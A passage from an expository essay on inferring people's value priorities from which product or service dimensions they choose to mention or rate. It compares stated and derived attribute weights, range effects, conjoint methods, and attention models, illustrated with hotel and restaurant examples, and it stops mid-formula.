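# Inferring Value Priorities from What People Choose to Evaluate

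## What a weight is and how a choice of topic might reveal it

People who review a product, answer an open question or rate a service usually judge only a few of the aspects they could. Market researchers have long treated that selection as evidence of priorities, reasoning that people talk about what matters to them. For example, a hotel guest might write that street noise kept her awake and that the breakfast was good, but not mention fire safety. She may not care more about breakfast than fire safety, even though this reasoning suggests that she does.

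Almost nobody would believe this of her, and her silence has several other possible explanations. She may have assumed the alarms worked, as she would in any hotel of that class. She could judge the noise and the breakfast from her own experience, but guests can't learn from an ordinary stay whether the fire doors would hold. (Researchers call the ease of telling whether an attribute is good or bad its evaluability.) She may not have thought about fire safety at all. The noise may have been much worse than she expected, and people write about what surprises them. Or the booking site's form may have had a box for breakfast and none for alarms.

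Still, given the same breakfast, a guest who cares about food is presumably more likely to write about it than a guest who does not, so her comment is some evidence about her priorities. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely she is to write and how well an analyst can control for the other causes of comment.

A dimension is one respect in which a person can judge a thing, such as price, quiet or cleanliness. Many authors call it an attribute, aspect or criterion. Its weight is how much a given change on that dimension moves the person's overall judgement or choice. A stated weight is the importance the person assigns to the dimension when asked directly. A derived weight is a statistical estimate, based on the person's choices or overall ratings, of how strongly the dimension affected them. A dimension's mention rate is how often people comment on it or rate it without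 having to, measured as a share of people or of occasions. If 30 of 100 reviews mention breakfast, its mention rate is 30 percent. A mention rate is not itself a weight, and the stated and derived weights it could be checked against often disagree.

### The additive model

Most work on weights assumes that people, or at least good decisions, add things up:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

V is the overall value of an option, xᵢ is its score on dimension i, and wᵢ is the weight of that dimension. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the usual convention, in which the worst level of each dimension scores 0, the best scores 1, and the weights add up to 1. V therefore ranges from 0, for an option that is worst on every dimension, to 1, for an option that is best on every dimension.

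Suppose the hotel guest has the weights below and is choosing between two hotels.

| Dimension | Weight | Score, hotel A | Score, hotel B | Weight × score, A | Weight × score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Breakfast | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Fire safety | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall value | | | | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Quiet puts B ahead by 0.18 and breakfast puts A ahead by 0.10, so she prefers B by 0.08. Fire safety has half of the total weight but contributes nothing to the difference, so someone who watched her make this choice could not tell that she cares about it.

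The formula may not fit a person's preferences. Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more dimensions, an additive function fits only if the dimensions are mutually preferentially independent, which means that her trade-offs among any of them do not depend on the levels of the rest. A guest might pay extra for a better breakfast only if her room were quiet enough for her to sleep late. Her trade-off between price and breakfast would then depend on noise, so no set of weights would describe her preferences correctly.

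Even when the condition holds, the scores can be unsuitable for adding. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. If an analyst asks her which quality level lies halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, she will naturally answer 0.6. But her preferences are additive only on a logarithmic scale, where the halfway point is about 0.45, so an additive model built on her answers can rank options in the wrong order. Adding up star ratings for separate dimensions carries the same risk, because the raters never had to trade one dimension against another.

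### Why a weight needs a range

The 0.3 weight on quiet has no meaning until we define 0 and 1 on the quiet scale. Let 0 be a room with 60 decibels of noise at night and 1 a room with 30, and suppose for simplicity that every decibel counts the same. The guest then values the full 30-decibel reduction at 0.3, or 0.01 per decibel.

Suppose she now chooses among hotels whose rooms all lie between 45 and 40 decibels and which are all equally safe in a fire, while the breakfasts still run from dreadful to excellent. If an analyst rescales the scores to fit these hotels, the swing from worst to best in quiet is worth only 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, while the swing in breakfast is still worth 0.2 and the swing in fire safety is worth 0. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives quiet 0.2, breakfast 0.8 and fire safety 0. Breakfast used to have two thirds of the weight of quiet and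 now has four times as much, though the guest's tastes haven't changed.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows what can go wrong when an analyst changes the range of a scale without adjusting the weights. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on her list cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst rescales price so that this $200 range covers the full scale but leaves the weight at 0.7, the cheapest car wins, even though the other two are at least as good on everything else. When scores are linear, the analyst can correct the error by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the new range to the old one and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. In Monat's example, the weight of price drops to about 0.18, and the most expensive car comes first.

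A person asked for a weight might report either of two things. Monat calls them the importance weight, which reflects how important the person thinks the dimension is, and the swing weight, which reflects how much the step from worst to best on that dimension matters compared with the same step on the others. The worst and best levels may come from the options at hand (a local scale) or from a wider range that the analyst sets without looking at the options (a global scale). The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) also distinguishes these two scales. With a local scale, only the swing weight belongs in the additive formula.

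The question "How important is quiet to you?" doesn't specify a range of noise levels, so the respondent has to supply one. She does not seem to take it from the options in front of her. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found that people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires. When Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, asked directly for importance, the weights were insensitive to the range. Monat takes such results to mean that people bring general weights to each decision and are reluctant to change them. If that is right, a stated weight and a derived weight can differ even when the person is honest and understands her own priorities. Mention rates have the same problem, because a review that mentions noise doesn't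 specify which range of noise the guest had in mind.

### Conjoint experiments

An analyst can derive weights only from data in which the dimensions vary, and in a real market they tend to vary together (quiet hotels may also be expensive). A conjoint experiment separates their effects. The researcher describes imaginary hotels by a handful of dimensions, sets the level of each at random, and asks people to score the hotels or choose between them, usually several times. Because the levels are random, hotels with a good breakfast are on average the same as hotels with a poor one in every other respect described, so any difference in how often people choose them comes from breakfast. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, showed how to estimate the causal effects of several dimensions at once from such data. Their main quantity is the average marginal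 component effect, which *Using conjoint experiments to analyze election outcomes* explains for political candidates as the average change in the probability of choosing a candidate when one attribute switches levels. If people choose 56 percent of the hotels with a good breakfast and 44 percent of those with a poor one, the effect of breakfast is 12 percentage points. Because this is an average over everyone in the study, a modest effect may conceal a minority who care a great deal. The researcher can also include hotels without smoke alarms, which the market may not offer, and so obtain a weight for fire safety that ordinary bookings would not yield. But the researcher chooses the ranges, and the weights depend on them here too. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* reports that a change of range affected all five measures it compared,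 including conjoint estimates.

### Salience, relevance and determinance

Whether fire safety is "important" to the guest also depends on the sense of the word. In a 1968 article on "determinant buying attitudes", James Myers and Mark Alpert distinguished the attributes buyers consider important from those that decide what they buy. Their example, as retold in Lindgren's *The Convergent Validity of Selected Methods of Determinant Attribute Identification*, was car safety. Many buyers regard safety as important but see no major difference in safety between models, so it does not decide which car they buy. Van Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues built on this article in *The validity of attribute-importance measurement* (2007), which reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring importance. They argued that importance itself has several dimensions and that different methods capture different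 ones.

The weight of a dimension can mean its salience, its relevance or its determinance. Salience is how readily a person thinks of the dimension or notices it. Relevance is how much it matters to her in general, given her values. Determinance is how much it determines her choice between the available options.

Air travel shows how far relevance and determinance can separate. Safety is arguably the most important quality of an airline, writes Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, yet airlines seldom compete on it, and statistical comparisons usually cannot tell the safety records of similar airlines in the same region apart. His model of the passenger is a version of the additive formula. She gains from convenient departure times and comfort, and she loses the fare and also θ times the probability of a crash, where θ is the harm she would attach to being in one. Suppose two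 airlines are alike in everything except fare and safety. She will choose the safer and more expensive one only if

θ > (difference in fare) ÷ (difference in crash probability)

In a made-up example where the safer airline charges $20 more and its chance of a crash is lower by one in ten million per flight, she pays the extra only if θ exceeds $200 million. As the two airlines become more alike in safety, this threshold rises without limit, and when they are equally safe, θ has no effect on the choice. An analyst with a complete record of bookings would then infer a weight of about zero for safety, even though the same passengers might refuse to board an airline they believed to be dangerous.

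A difference between options can decide a choice only if the person choosing notices it. Savage thinks that airlines do not offer extra safety partly because they expect passengers not to notice it.

Mikulic and Prebezac (2009), in *Analyzing the Potentials of Airline Service Elements to Impact Passenger Loyalty*, follow Van Ittersum and colleagues in holding that direct ratings of importance measure relevance and regression weights measure determinance. They describe relevance as something like an attitude, fairly stable over time, whereas determinance depends on how much the options differ. They warn that a low regression weight means only that a dimension does not explain variation in the data at hand. A failure on that dimension may still do a lot of damage to loyalty. Conversely, when every company provides the core of a service well enough, an extra that customers call minor may explain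 more of the differences in their loyalty. A hotel breakfast could easily be such an extra.

It is less clear which sense a mention rate belongs to. Myers and Alpert used ratings instead of mentions. They asked people to rate how important each dimension was and how much the brands differed on it, multiplied the two ratings, and averaged the products over respondents. But Lindgren also describes a simpler technique, "direct questioning". The researcher asks people what they consider important or why they bought one brand rather than another, counts how often each dimension comes up, and treats the most frequent ones as determinant. This is the simplest form of the inference about the hotel guest. But people answer an open question by searching their memories, so the count must partly reflect salience. The guest may write the same sentence about breakfast because it was the first thing she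 thought of, because she cares about food, or because it was the one thing that set this hotel apart from the last.

### The records

Analysts try to infer priorities from several kinds of records, each of which gives people a different kind of freedom in choosing what to evaluate. In an open-ended survey question, respondents name dimensions in their own words, and a coder sorts them into categories. Because everyone got the same question, the analyst at least knows how many people could have mentioned breakfast but did not.

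A review is looser because the guest decides whether to write at all before she decides what to write about, and customers who never post leave no trace in the data. Optional ratings narrow the choice again, since the site lists dimensions such as cleanliness, location and staff, and she rates some and leaves others blank. The list reminds her of dimensions she might have forgotten, but the ratings cannot show her interest in one that the site left out.

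Information search and gaze usually occur before the person has chosen anything. In a search study, the researcher may hide the facts about each hotel in cells on a screen and record which cells the person opens, and in what order. The filters she sets on a booking site are a rough equivalent. In a gaze study, an eye tracker logs where on the page she looks and for how long. She does not have to decide to report anything, and she may not know afterwards what she looked at.

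## Stated weights and weights derived from choices

An analyst who concludes from reviews that guests care a lot about breakfast needs something to check that conclusion against. She can ask guests how much weight they give to breakfast and other features, or she can estimate those weights from their bookings or overall scores. The two methods often give different answers, partly because both have faults.

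### Asking people for their weights

Stated weights usually come from a rating scale that runs from unimportant to very important. The scale is quick and familiar, but respondents can rate everything as very important because rating one thing highly doesn't require rating another lower. Chrzan and Golovashkina (2006), in *An empirical test of six stated importance measures*, tested this method and five alternatives on 1,284 customers of American casual dining restaurants. Each customer judged the importance of ten dimensions, such as the taste of the food and the cleanliness of the restaurant, using two of the six methods. The highest option on the rating scale was "critically important", which the researchers had found discourages people from bunching at the top. Even so, 81 percent of the ratings were "very important" or higher, and about 8 percent of respondents gave all ten dimensions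 the same rating.

Dividing 100 points among the dimensions forces a trade-off, which about 8 percent of the diners avoided by giving every dimension ten points. The method may also be less repeatable than direct rating. Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, collected weights from the same people twice. The two sets of weights favoured the same option 88 percent of the time with direct ratings, but only 74 percent with points.

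Best-worst choice, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, makes it almost impossible to call everything important. The diners saw four dimensions at a time and marked the most and least important, repeating this ten times. A statistical model then turned their answers into weights. The median diner needed 171 seconds for this task, compared with 38 for the ratings. Methods with no upper limit fared worse. When people could show importance by typing the letter I as often as they liked, some typed it once and one typed it 213 times.

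To test the weights, Chrzan and Golovashkina multiplied each diner's weights by that diner's scores for one restaurant chain, added the products, and correlated the total with the diner's overall satisfaction. The correlation was 0.62 for best-worst choice, 0.60 for points and 0.30 for ratings. Using the ratings as weights predicted satisfaction less well than using no weights. Correcting for how people use the scale raised the correlation for ratings to 0.48.

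Unlike these questions, swing weighting specifies the range the respondent should think about. The researcher asks the guest to imagine a hotel that is worst on everything, with 60 decibels at night and a dreadful breakfast, and asks which dimension she would raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. She then scores the other swings against it, and the researcher divides each score by the total. If quiet gets 100, breakfast 60 and location 40, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

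This reduces the range problem but does not remove it. Monat compares studies by an index that is 1 when people change their weights as much as the theory requires and 0 when they don't change them at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. In Fischer's experiments, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12, swing weights scored 0.62, and trade-off questions, which ask how much of one dimension a person would give up for another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Even at 0.62, the car buyer in Monat's example would cut the weight of price from 0.7 to only about 0.51, when the correct weight is about 0.18.

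*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* tested four weighting methods and found that answers to trade-off questions were the least consistent with one another. Swing weights were quite consistent but matched an external standard poorly. Pricing out, in which people put a money value on each change, matched that standard best, though its weights were unlike those from the other methods.

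### Deriving weights from scores and choices

Satisfaction surveys usually derive weights by regression. Customers score a restaurant overall and on each dimension, and the analyst estimates how much the overall score rises with each dimension's score. But someone who likes a restaurant tends to score everything about it highly, even how quickly the bill arrives, which psychologists call the halo effect. This makes the dimension scores rise and fall together, so the analyst cannot separate their effects on the overall score.

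*Driver Analysis* (Chrzan, 2022) shows how badly derived weights can mislead, using the same survey of 1,284 diners. The regression gave cleanliness a negative weight, which would mean that diners preferred dirtier restaurants, and only three of the ten weights were statistically significant. Simple correlations between each dimension and overall satisfaction ranged only from 0.39 to 0.54, so all the dimensions looked about equally important. Because these correlations included the same variation many times over, the dimensions appeared to explain 188 percent of the variation in satisfaction.

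Chrzan recommends averaging over orderings. The analyst adds the dimensions to the regression one at a time, notes how much each improves the prediction, repeats this for every possible order (about 3.6 million for ten dimensions), and averages the results. Taste then accounts for 28 percent of what the model explains and price for 9 percent. These results are stable, and two other modern methods nearly reproduce them. However, the ten dimensions together explained 36 percent of the variation in satisfaction, and only 8 of those 36 points belonged to one dimension alone. Averaging divides the rest by a sensible convention, but the data do not show that diners divide it the same way.

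In their original paper, Chrzan and Golovashkina did a version of this calculation and got a result much like the fire safety example. Cleanliness had the lowest derived weight of the ten, at 5 percent, although all six methods of asking put it in the top three. Server attentiveness had the second-highest derived weight, at 15 percent, but its stated weights were middling. The most likely explanation is that nearly all these restaurants were clean enough, while the service varied.

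A conjoint experiment avoids the halo because the researcher sets the dimensions at random. It is weaker when analysts turn the estimated effects into a single number for importance. They typically take the difference in estimated value between the best and worst levels of a dimension, so the number depends on which levels the researcher included. It may even depend on how many there were. *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes* discusses Currim, Weinberg and Wittink's observation that when people rank the options, the lowest weight a dimension can get is higher if it has three levels than if it has two. Adding a "fair" breakfast between the poor one and the excellent one might therefore increase the apparent importance of breakfast even though people's preferences haven't changed.

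### How well the methods agree

The average weights from Chrzan and Golovashkina's six ways of asking agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.87. Their correlations with the derived weights were lower, from 0.55 for the unlimited scale to 0.77 for best-worst choice. All these weights are averages over hundreds of people, and averaging removes both the noise in each person's answers and the differences between people. Agreement is likely to be much lower for a single guest.

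*Assessing Attribute Importance* (Jaccard, Brinberg and Ackerman, 1986) is the early study closest to the question of mention rates. It compared six measures of importance for two products, cars and birth control. Two of the measures resemble the comments and clicks that analysts work with. In one, people answered an open question by listing the attributes that mattered most to a purchase. The other used an information display board, which records what facts people look up before they choose. The other four were direct ratings, paired comparisons, a conjoint task, and a measure based on how likely people said they were to buy a product with a given feature.

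The measures agreed poorly. Martin and Winteregg, in *The Validity of Alternative Measures of Attribute Importance*, report that the 30 correlations (15 pairs of measures for each product) ranged from 0.15 to 0.68 and that only four were above 0.50. The highest were between direct ratings and the likelihood measure, which both ask people to judge a feature on its own. At most two of the 18 correlations involving the open question or the display board could therefore have been above 0.50. The features people listed unprompted or looked up were at best a rough guide to the weights from any other method.

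Some of this may be noise. If two measures are unreliable, they will correlate weakly even when they measure exactly the same thing. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

maximum correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Martin and Winteregg cite a 1984 study by Leigh, Mackay and Summers that measured people's weights twice. Reliability was 0.41 to 0.54 for conjoint weights and 0.38 to 0.51 for stated weights. By the formula, a stated and a conjoint weight that measured the same thing would correlate at only about 0.39 to 0.52. If Jaccard and colleagues' measures were equally noisy, many of their correlations were not far below this maximum.

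Noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement between measures. In a 1979 study by Heeler, Okechuku and Reid, also in Martin and Winteregg's review, the measures were more reliable (0.71 to 0.81, estimated by a different method), yet the conjoint weights and the display board correlated at 0.32. Stated weights correlated more strongly with both, at 0.59 with the conjoint weights and 0.53 with the display board. So in that study, asking people predicted their conjoint weights better than watching what they looked up.

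Neslin's 1981 comparison favoured "statistically revealed" weights over "self-stated" ones. Martin and Winteregg report correlations with people's preferences of 0.47 to 0.52 for direct ratings and 0.56 to 0.67 for the statistical models. The gap is modest, and neither approach recovered more than 66 percent of the original rankings.

Van Ittersum and colleagues offer another explanation for such results. They found that the ten common methods, taken together, lacked validity. But when they grouped the methods in the published studies by the sense of importance each was supposed to measure, the results agreed within groups and diverged between them. On this view, the open question did badly in 1986 because it measures salience, so there was no reason to expect it to match a conjoint weight. The explanation is plausible, though it is easier to fit a grouping to published correlations than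 to new ones. One co-author, Brian Wansink, has had other papers retracted. Maastricht University's record lists this one as published, with no notice of retraction, and sceptical readers can check the studies it re-examines.

Martin and Winteregg suspect, but did not test, that the methods disagreed partly because of who the participants were. Jaccard and colleagues studied college students, few of whom could have bought many cars. People who have never bought a product may have no settled weights, so each method may prompt them to make up a different answer. In a study of where students would go for spring break, which most had presumably thought about, a conjoint measure and the likelihood measure correlated at about 0.95.

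### Whether people know their own weights

Psychologists have studied the gap between stated and derived weights as a question of self-insight. In a typical experiment, a judge evaluates dozens of cases described on several dimensions, then states what weights she thinks she used. The researcher compares these with the weights derived from her evaluations. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early work in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* and were pessimistic about judges' self-insight. John and Edwards (1978) reexamined the evidence in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* and thought that conclusion was no longer justified, "if [it] ever" had been.

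One finding did recur. People state weights that are more even than the ones their judgements imply. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, people predicted the growth of developing countries from four facts about each, and they reported using far more of the facts than had a significant effect on their predictions. The usual reading is that people overrate the minor considerations. (A study of clinicians reading personality tests did not find this. On average, they reported using about as many of the test's scales as the statistics indicated.)

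Some of the unevenness comes from how the weights are calculated. John and Edwards describe a study in which Slovic compared two stockbrokers' stated weights with two statistical indices. The stated weights were close to the size of each dimension's effect on the brokers' judgements. They were more even than the share of variance each dimension explained, because that share grows with the square of the effect. If three dimensions have effects in the ratio 6:3:1, their shares of the explained variance are about 78, 20 and 2 percent. A broker who said "60, 30 and 10" would be right about the effects but would seem to exaggerate the small ones. Summers and colleagues used an index that multiplies a regression coefficient by a correlation, which also amounts to squaring when the dimensions are unrelated. Researchers may therefore have concluded that some people misunderstood their own weights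 when they had reported them correctly.

Stated weights also carry information about people's judgements. In a study by Cook and Stewart (1975), reported by John and Edwards, people evaluated applicants for financial aid on three dimensions and for graduate school on seven. Equal weights explained 62 percent of the variation in the aid judgements, stated weights 74 percent and regression weights 80 percent. For graduate school the figures were 39, 53 and 66 percent. Stated weights therefore closed two thirds of the gap between equal weights and regression weights in the easier financial aid task, and about half in the harder graduate school task.

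It is unclear whether experience helps. Martin and Winteregg's hypothesis implies that it should, but John and Edwards cite two studies that suggest the opposite. When Slovic and colleagues compared stockbrokers with students, the average stated and derived weights correlated at 0.34 for the brokers and 0.79 for the students. Slovic guessed that the brokers had come to judge stocks automatically, while the students had learned recently and could still describe the steps. Huber, Daneshgar and Ford found something similar among job applicants. Stated weights predicted inexperienced applicants' evaluations of jobs better than regression weights did, while regression weights were the better predictor for experienced applicants.

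The researchers also recorded which job each of the same applicants took, which gave a rare test against real behaviour. Stated weights had ranked that job first for 18 of the 30 applicants, and regression weights had done so for 9. The regression weights, which were derived from applicants' evaluations, predicted choices less well here than the stated weights did, though the sample is small and some applicants took a job because the one they wanted had gone.

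People may also know their weights better than they can state them in numbers. Around 1990, Reilly and Doherty showed people several weighting policies, and many could pick out their own. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that experiments like these compare two attempts to recover a policy, one by statistics and one by questioning. When the results differ, either attempt may have failed.

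In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which varied on nine dimensions, and then report the weights they had used. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up all the dimensions. To improve on this, Morris and colleagues also fitted simpler rules, such as deciding by a single dimension, and found that only 40 percent of participants used the full weighted sum. When each person's choices were modelled with the rule that fitted best, the average correlation between reported and derived weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had guessed an average of 0.44 for homes.

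About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one dimension, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. Other participants, who saw the choices and earned money for accuracy, were worse at naming the weights than the people who had chosen, so the choosers were not just inferring their weights from their own choices. This is strong evidence that people can know their weights, though the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and asked them about it straight afterwards, whereas a guest who fills in a survey a month after her stay has neither advantage.

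A newer undergraduate thesis, Farber's *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), seems to contradict this result. In it, 471 people chose between foods described on nine dimensions and then ranked the dimensions. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the dimension that their choices implied mattered most to them, where guessing would give about 11 percent. Farber interprets this as limited self-awareness. But each person made just 27 choices, which is very few for estimating nine weights, and more than half of the participants showed no systematic strategy. If the derived weights were mostly noise, even people with perfect self-knowledge would have matched them only about as often as by guessing. Another possible explanation is that people choose food less systematically than homes.

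### Which benchmark suits which claim

What an analyst should compare a mention rate with depends on what she wants to say about the guests.

| Claim | Suitable benchmark | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet matters to guests in general | Best-worst choice or 100 points | The question sets no range |
| Guests would accept a worse breakfast for a room 10 decibels quieter | Conjoint experiment, or swing weights over the same range | The result depends on the levels the researcher picks |
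| Quiet decides which of these hotels guests book | Model of actual bookings | Quiet hotels may differ in other ways too |
| Quiet explains how satisfied guests are | Regression on overall scores, with shared variation divided up | Halo effect |

A claim about guests' deeper values, such as security or pleasure, would need a value questionnaire instead.

A weight derived from choices is sometimes better evidence than a stated weight, because choosing means giving something up and answering a survey doesn't. A guest may say in a survey that she cares about a hotel's carbon emissions because it sounds good, and then never pay a dollar to reduce them. But if a booking site hides the cleaning fee until the last page, her bookings would imply that she hardly minds the fee, when in fact she hadn't seen it. If she says that fees matter to her, her answer is the better evidence. And if all the hotels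 are equally safe, only the survey can provide evidence of how much she values fire safety.

The analyst also can't always settle the matter by checking which weights predict better. John and Edwards note that when good features tend to go together, almost any set of weights ranks the options in nearly the same order. If the hotels with the best breakfasts are also the quietest, a guest who cares only about breakfast and one who cares only about quiet will book the same ones. Weights matter more when each option is better than the others at something, so a test of weights should use options like these. The test should also match the level of the claim. An analyst who says that reviews reveal the priorities of individual guests needs a benchmark for each guest, measured twice. Without the second measurement, she can't tell whether a correlation of 0.4 is a failure or close to the highest she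 could have got.

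## Why a person comments on one dimension and not another

The hotel guest who wrote about noise and breakfast had several reasons for choosing those subjects, and how much she cares about them was only one. An analyst who wants to work back from her comments to her weights needs some account of how the reasons combine. A simple one is

logit P(mention i) = b·wᵢ·dᵢ + g·aᵢ − cᵢ

P(mention i) is the probability that she comments on dimension i. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so a logit of 0 means a 50 percent chance, 2 means about 88 percent and −2 about 12 percent. Here wᵢ is the weight of the dimension, and dᵢ is the size of the deviation between what she got and what she expected. The term aᵢ is how useful the comment is to its audience, and cᵢ is the effort it takes her to judge the dimension and find words for it. The constants b and g set how strongly the first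 two terms affect her.

The formula is an illustration, not an established law. Multiplying weight by deviation assumes that a guest has little reason to mention something she doesn't care about, even if it greatly surprised her, or something she cares about that was exactly as she expected. But some guests write "spotless as always", and accounting for them would require an additional term for weight alone. The formula also treats each dimension separately, although a guest who has written three sentences about the noise may not have the patience to write about the breakfast.

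A guest may comment on different things about the same stay depending on her audience. In a note to the manager, she might mention a dripping tap, which the manager can fix. In a public review, she might leave out the tap and warn future guests about the street.

### What mention rates leave open

Suppose that b is 20 and g is 1, and that the guest has the weights she had earlier. The other numbers are invented.

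| Dimension | Weight | Deviation | Use to audience | Cost | Logit | Chance of a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Breakfast | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Fire safety | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5% |

Fire safety has the largest weight but the smallest chance of a mention. The alarms were just what she expected, so the deviation is 0 and the weight has no effect on the chance, which would be 5 percent even if she didn't care about fire safety at all.

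An analyst who has only the reviews sees just the last column. An 80 percent mention rate for quiet fits a weight of 0.3 with a deviation of 0.4 as well as it fits a weight of 0.6 with a deviation of 0.2. It also fits a weight of 0.1 if noise is easy enough to write about (a cost of 0.4 instead of 2). More reviews would make the 80 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these combinations. More dimensions wouldn't help either, because each adds one mention rate and four unknowns.

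Comparing two groups on the same dimension removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose 80 percent of business travellers and 60 percent of families who stayed in the same hotel on the same nights mention the noise. If both groups heard the same noise, had the same expectations, and found a comment equally useful and equally easy to write, the last two terms cancel. The difference between the logits, about 0.98, then equals b·d times the difference in weights. With b at 20 and d at 0.4, business travellers give quiet about 0.12 more weight than families do. An analyst can tell which group cares more about quiet even without knowing b or d.

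The assumption about expectations is the weakest. Guests who care a lot about quiet may choose hotels that promise it, sleep well and have nothing to report, so their reviews would make them look indifferent. Or they may expect so much quiet that ordinary corridor noise counts as a large deviation. To separate the terms, a researcher has to vary the deviation while holding the other terms constant, which ordinary reviews rarely allow.

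The terms may also affect one another. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a person can be unsure what something is worth to her but still know, on each dimension, whether it is better than some point of comparison. A guest may not know what a 45-decibel room is worth to her, but she knows that it was louder than her last one. If that is right, a clear deviation (d) gives her something to report and also makes the dimension easier to judge (lowering c), so an analyst who treats d and c as independent will attribute the effect of one to the other.

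### Attention that skips a weighty dimension

The guest has to notice a deviation before she can comment on it. Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, gives a rule for what a person with limited attention will look at. In principle, thousands of things bear on any decision (his examples include interest rates in Hungary and the state of the Amazonian forest), and nobody can consider them all. The decision maker in his model therefore gives each one a level of attention mᵢ between 0 and 1. In the hotel example, a guest who gives a dimension attention of 0 assumes it is at its usual level. With attention of 1 she sees its true level, and with 0.5 her estimate is halfway between the two.

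Inattention makes her overall judgement less accurate. If a dimension differs from its usual level by x and she takes in only a share m of the difference, her judgement is off by (1 − m)·w·x. In Gabaix's basic example, the harm from an error is half its square. Averaged over many hotels, the harm from neglecting dimension i is then

½(1 − mᵢ)²Lᵢ, where Lᵢ = (wᵢsᵢ)²

and sᵢ is the spread of the dimension, measured as its standard deviation. Attention has a cost too, which is k for each unit. She chooses the levels of attention that minimise the total:

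Σ [½(1 − mᵢ)²Lᵢ + k·mᵢ]

If the dimensions vary independently, she can solve for each one separately. A little more attention to dimension i saves her (1 − mᵢ)Lᵢ in errors and costs her k in effort, so she adds attention until the two are equal. That gives mᵢ = 1 − k/Lᵢ. If Lᵢ is smaller than k, even the first bit of attention costs more than it saves, and she pays none. The full solution is

mᵢ = max(0, 1 − k/Lᵢ)

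Let k be 0.02, and suppose a guest scores safety and friendliness on the same five-point scale. Safety has a weight of 0.5 per point, but hotels barely differ on it, so its spread is only 0.2. L is then (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.01 and k/L is 2, so her attention to safety is 0. Friendliness has a weight of 0.2 and a spread of 1.0, so L is 0.04, k/L is 0.5 and her attention to it is 0.5. She is right to ignore safety, given the effort that attention takes, even though it matters two and a half times as much to her per point as friendliness.

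A dimension passes the rule if its weight times its spread exceeds the square root of k, here about 0.14. Safety would pass if its spread rose above 0.28. News of a few hotel fires might raise it that far by convincing her that hotels differ more in safety than she had thought. She would then start to check the exits, even though her weight for safety had not changed.

Whether attention falls to exactly zero depends on the shape of the cost function. If the cost of attention were k·m² instead of k·m, safety would get an attention of 0.2 and friendliness 0.5, and every dimension with any weight and spread would get some attention. Gabaix recommends the linear cost because it is the only one in this family that allows zero attention without sudden jumps. He concedes that no experiment has established the exact form, though he thinks the psychology of limited attention supports its general outline.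 The estimates he cites from real markets suggest attention is often partial. People responded to taxes as if their attention were 0.35. For car buyers' attention to petrol prices, one study's estimate was 0.72, and another's results were consistent with full attention.

This affects the benchmark as well as the comments. A guest who notices half of every difference in friendliness and none in safety will choose hotels as if friendliness had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2 and safety had a weight of 0 instead of 0.5. If someone told her that the fire doors were locked, her choice would reflect the full weight of safety. Gabaix warns that economists may misread responses to prices in the same way, taking a weak response for a lack of interest when the buyer wasn't paying attention. So if mention rates and derived weights both rank friendliness above safety, their agreement doesn't confirm that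 she cares more about friendliness, because inattention may have distorted both.

Attention in this model depends on how much a dimension usually varies, because a guest has to decide where to look before she knows what she will find. The deviation dᵢ in the mention formula depends on what happened during this stay. Replacing dᵢ with mᵢdᵢ, the part of the deviation that she noticed, combines the two. A guest who never checked the alarm then makes no comment about it, even if it was broken.

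### When prominence changes the weight

In Gabaix's model, the underlying weight of a dimension stays the same whether or not the person attends to it. Other economists have proposed that a dimension's prominence changes the weight itself, at least while the person is choosing.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, describe a man choosing between a French wine at $20 and an Australian one at $10. He thinks the French wine is 50 percent better, but it costs twice as much, so he buys the Australian one. At a restaurant the same bottles cost $60 and $50, and he orders the French. In their theory an attribute is salient when it stands out from the average of the options. One measure they use is

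salience = |a − ā| ÷ (a + ā)

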